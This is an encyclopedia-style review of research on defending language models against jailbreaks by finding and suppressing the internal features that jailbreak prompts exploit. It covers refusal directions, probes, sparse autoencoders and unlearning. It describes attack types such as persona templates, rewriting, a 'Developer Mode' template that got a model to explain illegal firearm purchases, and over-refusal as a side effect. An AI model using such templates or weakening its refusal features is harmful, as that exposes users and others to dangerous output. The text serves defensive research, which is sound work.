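# Selective forgetting of jailbreak features in language models

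## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a language model answers a request its developers trained it to refuse. Selective forgetting of jailbreak features is a proposed defence against such prompts. The defender looks for the internal features that the wording exploits and changes the model so that they lose their effect, without blocking the prompt itself. The idea draws on research that traced attacks on image classifiers to features of the data, and on machine unlearning, the study of how to remove specific knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. As of late 2026, researchers have made several partial attempts at it, but it remains a research direction.

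### One request, two answers

A chat model may refuse to write a fake charity appeal, then comply when the user pastes the same request into a template that casts the model as a fictional character with no rules. The request and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in both cases, so the template must have changed something the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

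A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and describe each layer as two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

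The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the text up to position $i$, and the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Because attention brings in earlier text, a template before the request changes the activations on the request's words.

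A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features, among them single neurons, directions, and the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Other researchers look for features with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves the mathematical form open but requires that a feature's activation predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. The causal condition matters most for a defence, because forgetting something that merely accompanies jailbreaks would leave them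 working. The same review warns that a known feature may be only one of several representations of its concept, giving refusal as an example.

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, sort the ways around this training into two groups. Wrapper attacks put the original request inside a template, as in the charity example. Re-writer attacks paraphrase the request or replace its wording altogether, often using another language model.

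Different jailbreaks change a model's activations in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small open models. It tracked a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Plain harmful requests scored high on both. A persona template lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Automated rewriting lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. Disguising the request as code lowered both, so the prompt resembled a harmless one on these two measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found jailbreaks that reduce the refusal signal while leaving the model's internal representation of harm intact. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a machine-optimised string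 to the end of a harmful request lowered the refusal signal to roughly the level of harmless requests, though they studied only one such string on one small model.

So in the charity example, the model probably still represented the request as harmful, but the template weakened the signal that normally turns this into a refusal. The rewriting result is harder to explain this way, because the refusal signal was on and the model still answered. This suggests that something besides this signal also affects whether the model refuses. Chua and colleagues found that both signals were strong again over the first 32 tokens of the answer for the persona and rewriting attacks, but by then the model had already started to comply.

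A jailbreak feature is a feature whose change helps a jailbreak succeed. The template may strengthen the feature, as with a representation of "this is fiction", or weaken it, as with the refusal signal. A jailbreak feature is distinct from a feature that encodes the harmful content, here whatever the model has learned about charity scams.

Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that yield a harmful answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as the fraction of request and attack-string pairs that jailbreak the model. The rate depends heavily on the model and the attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. The median method succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B and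 26% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best method succeeded 14% of the time on the Llama model and more than 90% on the Mistral model. Four different methods ranked first across the five models, so an average over attacks can obscure how well the most effective attack on a given model works.

The rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. The judge that Kirch and colleagues used counts an answer as harmful even if it carries a warning, but not if it is incoherent. A defence that damaged the model until it produced nonsense would therefore score very well, which is a real danger for a method that removes things from a model.

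### A clause in a list

The proposal appears in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what unlearning can and cannot do for safety. Unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour. In a short passage on adversarial attacks and jailbreaks, the survey suggests that protection could involve "selective forgetting of features associated with adversarial examples".

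The survey makes this proposal in one clause of a sentence that also suggests training with weighted adversarial examples, so that the model reacts less to attack patterns, and checking the result with robustness tests. For the training, it cites work on latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand perturbed activations. For the tests, it cites a paper that uses unlearning to trace influential training data. It cites nothing for forgetting features, and the passage doesn't explain how to find the features or make a model forget them. The closest the survey comes to a method elsewhere is a mention of Farrell and colleagues, who used SAEs to act on features related to knowledge the model should forget. Those features encode content, though, which is not what a jailbreak template works on.

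The clause carries little authority because it only names a possibility. Whether the idea is any good depends on experiments that other people have run, often using other names for it.

The survey also contains the main objection to its own suggestion. Its introduction says that unlearning can help remove the effects of poisoned training data, but that "safety bypasses can emerge from necessary system functionalities that cannot be removed". The character template, for example, works partly because the model can take on a role when a user asks for one. A model without that ability might resist the template, but it would also be useless for writing dialogue or rehearsing a job interview.

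Assogba and colleagues built a defence that shifts jailbreak features while the model runs, and compared it with other defences on four models. Across models, the ability to follow instructions fell roughly linearly as safety rose. Under their defence, however, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, even when safety improved greatly. This is roughly what one would expect if jailbreaks depend on instruction following, which every chat model needs.

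The association has a second possible explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. If that is right, a jailbreak feature and a useful function could be separate but share neurons, so an imprecise edit would damage both. Better tools for telling features apart would then reduce the damage. But if the jailbreak feature is the useful function, such tools will not help, and the defender has to decide how much of the function to give up. The case for or against selective forgetting depends largely on which of these is more common, and that cannot be determined from a correlation between two test scores.

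### Fragile features in image classifiers

The proposal's vocabulary comes from image-recognition research that predates jailbreaks. In that field, an adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors come from features that do predict the label but become unreliable under tiny changes to the image. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as accidents of high-dimensional data or of limited training sets.

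Their definitions make this exact. A feature $f$ is a function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

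$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition but not the robustness condition. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so a classifier learns non-robust features as readily as it learns features like ears and tails.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that such features carry real information. They assigned each training image a random target class, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier put it in that class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong throughout the training set. A new classifier trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3%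 for normal training. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the robust features were consistently associated with the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

Another of their experiments comes closer to forgetting. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant classifier relied on. Ordinary training on this filtered set produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Removing the fragile features removed much of the vulnerability, but they removed those features from the data before training, which is much easier than removing them from a finished model.

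A later paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), distinguishes fragile features that are artefacts of the dataset, and independent of the robust features, from fragile features that overlap with patterns the robust features also use. A defender could remove the artefacts with little harm to the model, but not the overlapping features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", attacks that exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights and use no such feature, so there is nothing for the model to forget. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for causes other than fragile features.

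It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that pixels vary continuously whereas text consists of discrete tokens, which makes it harder to search for attacks by following gradients. The two senses of "feature" are connected, since projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number per input, which is a feature in the older sense. A more serious difference seems to be in how usefulness can be measured. With an image classifier, one can measure how well a fragile feature predicts the correct label. A chat model has no single correct label, so the value of a jailbreak feature to ordinary users has to be measured indirectly, for example with tests of instruction following. The image results are a reason to look for jailbreak features, but they are at best weak evidence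 that a model could do without them.

### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, spell the parts out as

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big], \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big].$$

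*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still presents essentially this form as typical. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts a given response to prompt $x$. The forget set $D_f$ holds examples whose effect the developer wants to remove, each with a replacement response $y_f$, such as a refusal or "I don't know". The retain set $D_r$ holds examples on which behaviour must stay the same. Raising $\lambda$ preserves more of the model's other behaviour but makes it forget less, and may stop it from forgetting at all.

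The forget term can either steer the model towards a replacement response or push it away from the original one, a difference that can confuse readers who compare papers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the second approach. Its forget loss is the ordinary prediction error on the forget set, with a minus sign in the objective so that training increases the error. This method is simple, but Liu and colleagues note that it can end in collapse, with the model losing its general abilities. According to *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), the retain term is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the original model.

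To forget a jailbreak feature as such, the forget term has to act on activations, for instance by penalising the feature's strength, or the developer has to confine the update to the weights that produce the feature. If the forget set simply contains successful jailbreak prompts, with a refusal as the replacement response, the forget term is just more refusal training. It doesn't refer to a feature, and the model can reach a low loss by learning to spot the particular templates in the set. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that methods that start from a forget set generally have trouble with unseen harmful expressions, paraphrases and jailbreak-style inputs, because nobody can list them all.

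The retain set must also be chosen carefully to include harmless uses of whatever the jailbreak exploits, such as playing characters or completing odd templates. If it holds only encyclopedia questions, the loss will not reflect that the model has stopped doing these things for honest users. The likely side effect is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues mention as a risk whenever a refusal response spreads beyond its intended targets.

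Some defences change the model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. This is suppression rather than forgetting in the strict sense, because switching the intervention off restores the old behaviour. Barez and colleagues use "forget" loosely to cover both.

### Three things a defence can act on

Papers on jailbreak defence often describe removing a vulnerability without specifying what the defence removes. In the charity example, it could remove at least three different things, and these options fail in different ways.

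The proposal is a defence that acts on the jailbreak feature. It would weaken the effect of the character template and leave the model's knowledge of fraud intact. Kirch and colleagues make the same distinction between what triggers a jailbreak and what counts as harmful output. The weakness of this defence is that the model will still answer a prompt whose wording works through a different feature.

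A defence can instead remove the harmful knowledge from the model, so that the wording of a request no longer matters. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer unlearning to refusal training, which attackers can bypass, but adds that current methods may only obscure the knowledge. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless pieces. The approach looks close to hopeless for a fake charity appeal, because the skill involved is persuasive writing. It makes more sense for specialised knowledge, such as how to produce a toxin.

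The remaining candidate is the model's dependence on a single refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues found, in 13 open chat models, that one direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. If so, many differently worded jailbreaks could succeed by lowering the same signal, and a defender might do better to make refusal depend on more than one signal. Chua and colleagues attempt this by training the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, so an attack has to lower both. The idea of a single refusal direction is a simplification, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper attributes this to a core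 of refusal features shared by all the groups, alongside others specific to the type of request.

A change in any of the three could lower the attack success rate. Telling them apart requires examining the activations and testing the defence against both held-out attacks, which the developers did not use when building it, and adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts in response to the defended model's behaviour. A defence that has only learned to recognise a template may do well on familiar prompts but fail against both kinds of attack.

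## How the features behind a jailbreak are identified

To find jailbreak features, researchers run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in a known way and compare its activations. They extract features from the activations by taking a difference of means, training a probe, or using a sparse autoencoder. These methods find features that correlate with a jailbreak. To show that a feature helps the jailbreak succeed, researchers have to change it and see whether the model answers differently.

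### Paired prompts and recorded activations

The choice of prompts largely determines what a comparison can find. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones reveals features that track harm or refusal. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 harmful instructions and 500 ordinary ones in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. To see what a jailbreak's wording does, researchers instead compare a request with the same request inside a jailbreak. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) uses such pairs, changing the framing (to fiction or technical documentation, for example) but not the underlying request. The model also stays the same, so any change in a feature must come from the framing.

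Comparing jailbreak prompts with loosely matched harmless prompts gives results that are hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak attempts with harmless questions, some on unrelated topics such as photosynthesis. A feature that appears only in the jailbreak attempt could then represent the jailbreak template, the harmful subject or the change of topic.

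Researchers also have to choose which of the model's internal numbers to record. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. Most studies therefore record these numbers at only one or two token positions. Common choices are the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model begins to answer. These positions differ because chat software puts every request into a fixed format, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark the start of the model's turn.

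### The difference of means

The simplest method averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at the chosen layer and token. The set $D_+$ might contain harmful requests and $D_-$ harmless ones. The resulting direction, $\hat r$, is scaled to length one.

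Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give $(3, 5)$ and $(5, 5)$, and two harmless ones give $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, so their difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection $\hat r \cdot h$ gives each activation $h$ a score along this direction. The score is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.4$ for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average.

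To remove the direction from an activation, one subtracts the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The activation for the second harmful request, $(5, 5)$, scores 7. Subtracting $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which scores zero. The subtraction does not change the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction.

An activation with a score of zero is unlike either set, though, because the harmless requests in the example average 1.4. This may be why Yu and colleagues saw the model's performance drop considerably when they zeroed a direction in early tests. They switched to setting the score to its harmless average, which in the example means adding back $1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ to get $(1.64, 0.52)$. Anyone who wants a model to forget a direction faces the same problem, since deleting it outright can do damage unrelated to what the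 feature represents.

The method also picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful requests are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, part of the direction will represent grammar.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe learns to tell the two sets apart. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, trained probes on safe and harmful prompts, layer by layer, in five models. They then examined prompts from seven jailbreak methods and found that the jailbreaks shifted the activations towards those of safe prompts. Kirch and colleagues trained probes on their 35 attack methods to see whether what a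 probe learns from some attacks carries over to others.

The weights $w$ also define a direction, which may differ from the difference of means. In the two-number example, a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the sets, would give a direction of roughly $(0.24, 0.97)$. The first number gets little weight because the second already separates the sets perfectly. A probe is trained only to sort prompts correctly, so it can miss features that the model relies on and use others that the model does not.

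Both methods need a labelled contrast chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It first encodes an activation $x$ as a long list of feature strengths $f$, then decodes the list back into an approximation $\hat x$ of the activation:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

$W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry has its own direction in $W_d$, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can look for jailbreak features by comparing $f$ across paired prompts. Assogba and colleagues use SAE features in this way to choose what their defence shifts.

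An SAE can only be used to find features it learned from its training text. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, found the features of a Llama model much easier to interpret than those of Gemma 2. They attribute this to the Llama SAE's training data, which included chats, whereas the Gemma SAE was trained on general text such as web pages and code. They also warn that SAE directions may not be the best ones for explaining jailbreaks.

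### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this research came from the simplest method, difference of means. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged each model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, at the tokens that follow the request, and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Removing this direction stopped their 13 models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

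Yu and colleagues then asked whether jailbreaks produce the same effect through the prompt alone. They ran four attacks on small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, using 400 harmful requests: machine-optimised suffixes, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the successful prompts and computed the average change in activations from the plain request to the jailbreak version. They compared this change with the reverse of the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all but the earliest layers, every attack moved the activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

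To test the link, they intervened while the model processed a successful jailbreak, resetting the prompt's score along the refusal direction to the average for the plain harmful requests. In the two-number example, a jailbreak prompt at $(3, 1)$ scores 2.6, and resetting its score to 6.4 moves it to $(5.28, 4.04)$. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks, and the quality of the model's text did not suffer. This is better evidence than the cosine similarity, because the reset would have changed little if the attacks had not lowered the score. For these attacks and models, the drop in the score was probably necessary for success.

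The experiment doesn't show what lowered the signal. A character template and a string of optimised tokens might both weaken refusal by acting on different features early in the model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) makes a similar point, describing work on the refusal direction as a "downstream" analysis of an earlier step in which the model identifies harm. The distinction matters for selective forgetting because a defender wants the model to keep the refusal direction and forget the features that suppress it.

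*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* looks for features of that kind. It starts from a safety feature that is active when the model refuses, and finds neighbouring features that suppress it. When the researchers strengthened these suppressors on a harmful prompt the model had refused, without changing the prompt or any other features, the model became more likely to comply. The suppressors fit the definition of a jailbreak feature well, and they are a more plausible target for forgetting than the refusal direction. However, strengthening them could also affect the answer in ways other than through the safety feature. Repeating the experiment with the safety feature held fixed would show how much of the effect depends on it.

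### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes to tell these apart. They collected harmful requests the model had answered and harmless requests it had refused, then checked whether each resembled the harmful requests it refused or the harmless requests it answered.

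At the last token of the request, the model's representation of a harmful request that it went on to answer still resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, it resembled those of harmless requests that the model answers. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness by the end of the request and its decision to refuse a few tokens later. On Llama 2, the directions at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

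Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone could not show that the two directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

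In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing to answer it. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by directly producing words that express refusal. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer in any deeper sense. If the direction is shallow in this way, a defence that only strengthens it makes the model more likely to start with an apology, without changing how it judges the request.

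The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may also resolve an apparent conflict. Yu and colleagues found that automated rewriting moves activations against the refusal direction, whereas Chua and colleagues found that it leaves the refusal signal on and lowers harmfulness. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn. If that means the last token of the request, their "refusal feature" may be close to what Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness. The layer also matters, because Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and are most distinct in the late layers. Researchers who measure only the middle layers could easily find a single signal, even though two can be distinguished at layer 27.

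Because harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, what a defender should make the model forget depends on the attack. In the charity example, the feature to forget is whatever in the character template stops the model from refusing a request it recognizes as harmful. If the attacker instead rewrites the request until it looks innocent, the model doesn't recognize the harm, so repairing the link between harmfulness and refusal at the prompt will not help. There may be no distinct feature to forget in this case, because the model has misread the request. The forget set should exclude both the harmfulness and refusal representations, since a successful defence needs them.

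A defender who relies on the harmfulness signal would have to deal with more variety, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They also used the signal to build a detector that caught 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks in one model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, caught 17.8%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at the same rate of false alarms, the monitors did no better than the model's own behaviour. It also cites work by Karne, who found that monitors flag refused requests more often than answered ones and attributed this to explicit wording, which makes both flagging and refusal more likely. A supposed harmfulness direction may therefore partly represent how explicitly a request is worded.

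### Correlated and causal features

The methods above can find features that don't cause the jailbreak. In the charity example, one feature might represent "this prompt describes a character". Any of the methods would find it, because it is active whenever someone uses the template and inactive on the plain request. But it is just as active when the template fails, and when someone asks the same character to write a notice for a real bake sale, so removing it could leave the jailbreak working. Comparing successful and failed uses of the same template would rule out some of these features, but not those that accompany success without causing it.

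Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that such features can make a probe fail on unfamiliar data. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but on two other datasets of harmful requests they detected at most 43%, and in one case none.

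To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. The probes had learned the style of the datasets and certain trigger words. The training comparison failed to isolate a representation of harm, though the models may still have one. A probe trained on plain and templated requests could fail in the same way, by learning the template.

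A feature clearly related to safety can still poorly predict whether an attack works. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined, but the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful. Those jailbreaks used distracting text and poems. This suggests that the drop in the signal is not the whole cause of a jailbreak's success, because a larger drop would then generally mean more success.

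*From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (2026) states the general rule that only an intervention can show that a feature is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can remove a feature from a successful jailbreak and see whether refusal returns, or add it to a refused request and see whether the model complies. They can also use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Adding a feature requires choosing a strength, because too little has no effect and too much produces nonsense. Patching avoids this problem because the copied values come from a real prompt.

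Evidence that a vector affects refusal is more convincing when adding it and subtracting it are both tested. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* computed the average difference between harmful prompts that got past refusal and those the model refused. Adding this vector to refused prompts got 20% to 70% of them past refusal, and subtracting it from prompts that had got past refusal made the model refuse nearly all of them. The vector clearly affects the outcome, but it combines everything that differs between the two groups, probably including the refusal direction in reverse, so the test does not identify a particular feature to forget.

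A change to the model's activations may also alter the answer just because it is large. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which text in the input tries to override the developer's instructions. The study took the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted the injection and patched it into runs in which the model had complied. As controls, it patched in activations from harmless runs, activations from other compliant runs, and random noise of the same size. These controls had much smaller effects, so the content of the patch mattered and not just its size. For jailbreaks, it is equally important to test the change on harmless requests. If the change also makes the model refuse a harmless request, such as one for a bake-sale notice, it has only increased refusal in general.

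How strongly a feature responds to an attack is a poor guide to what removing it will do. Wagle and colleagues tried 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four succeeded. Removing the top three features that had emerged under each successful attack did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. They take this as evidence that jailbreaks work through many distributed pathways. Four cases are too few to establish this, and because the prompts were loosely paired, some of the removed features may have represented only the new topic.

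### Explaining a single jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja chose features by their effect on the model's output. They did not look for one mechanism behind all jailbreaks, but asked which few changes would make the model refuse a particular prompt that had got past it. Their method, LOCA, starts from a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It matches the tokens of the two prompts, stretching or shortening the original where necessary, and patches the jailbreak's activations along one SAE direction at one token at a time:

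$$\tilde h_j = h_j - (v \cdot h_j)\,v + (v \cdot h_o)\,v$$

Here $h_j$ is an activation from the jailbreak, $h_o$ is the matching activation from the original request, and $v$ is the SAE direction, scaled to length one. The formula removes the jailbreak's score along $v$, as in the projection example, and adds the original request's score.

Testing every combination of token and direction would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each patch from

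$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big]\,\big[(h_{o,i} - h_{j,i}) \cdot v\big].$$

$\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the jailbreak's probabilities for the first word of the answer, $p_j$, are from those of the refused request, $p_o$. The first bracket estimates how quickly this gap changes as the activation of token $i$ moves along $v$, and the second is the distance the patch would move it. LOCA makes the patch with the most negative product, then recalculates everything because one patch can change the effect of the next. It repeats this for up to 20 patches. The results got worse when Kumar and Ahuja fixed the ranking at the start or averaged the first bracket over all tokens.

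Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection and kept pairs in which the model refused the original but answered the jailbreak. On Llama-3.1-8B, where 225 pairs qualified, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight patches in the early layers. It needed about nine on Gemma-3-27B, ten on Qwen-3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches. Steering along the refusal direction, by contrast, changes the activation of every token in the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens.

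The patches are also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' account of where refusal forms. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards the tokens after the request and towards punctuation.

In one example, a template told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode", and the model then explained how to buy firearms illegally. Two patches in layer 11 were enough to make it refuse. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the second weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the template had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task. The code feature may therefore be a jailbreak feature that the model also needs for ordinary work. In layer 3, the explanation took five patches and was harder to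 follow. The last patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted that feature.

LOCA measures refusal by the first word of the answer, which can be misleading because some jailbreaks get the model to open with a refusal and then comply. In about 10% of eligible pairs on Llama, the answers to the original prompt and the jailbreak began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also used a separate model to evaluate full answers for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods.

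It is less certain that the patched features are the ones the jailbreak changed. Matching tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja guess that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information, so it makes little difference which one supplies the patch. If so, some patches may restore refusal by adding a general danger signal, without undoing anything specific to the template. LOCA also takes its patch values from the original, refused request, which a deployed model does not have when a disguised request arrives. A defender would have to learn in advance which features to change, which is practical only if the same few features recur across many jailbreaks.

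## Whether different attacks use the same features

A defender can only study attacks that already exist. If different attacks work by changing the same few features, making a model forget those features should also protect it against wordings nobody has tried yet. If each attack depends on its own features, the defender has to find and repair every weakness separately, usually after someone has exploited it. Attacks could also share only some features, in which case the defence would weaken unfamiliar attacks without reliably stopping them.

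Published studies seem to disagree about whether different attacks use the same features. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features. Three other groups have found some transfer, either between jailbreaks or between models.

### Predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed

Kirch and colleagues gave five open models the same 10,800 prompts, made from 300 harmful requests. Each request appeared in its plain form and in one version for each of 35 attack methods. The methods include personas, demands for a fixed answer format, encodings such as base64, and machine-optimised suffixes. An automatic judge then labelled each answer as harmful or not.

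These probes were trained to predict whether an attack would work, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Most of the probes described so far separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but here every request is harmful. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Some of the probes were linear, computing a weighted sum as in the earlier formula. Others had a small hidden layer of eight units:

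$$p = \sigma\big(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe detect combinations, such as a persona that matters only when the prompt also dictates how the answer begins. A third kind of probe was a small transformer. For their main results, Kirch and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over all layers of the model.

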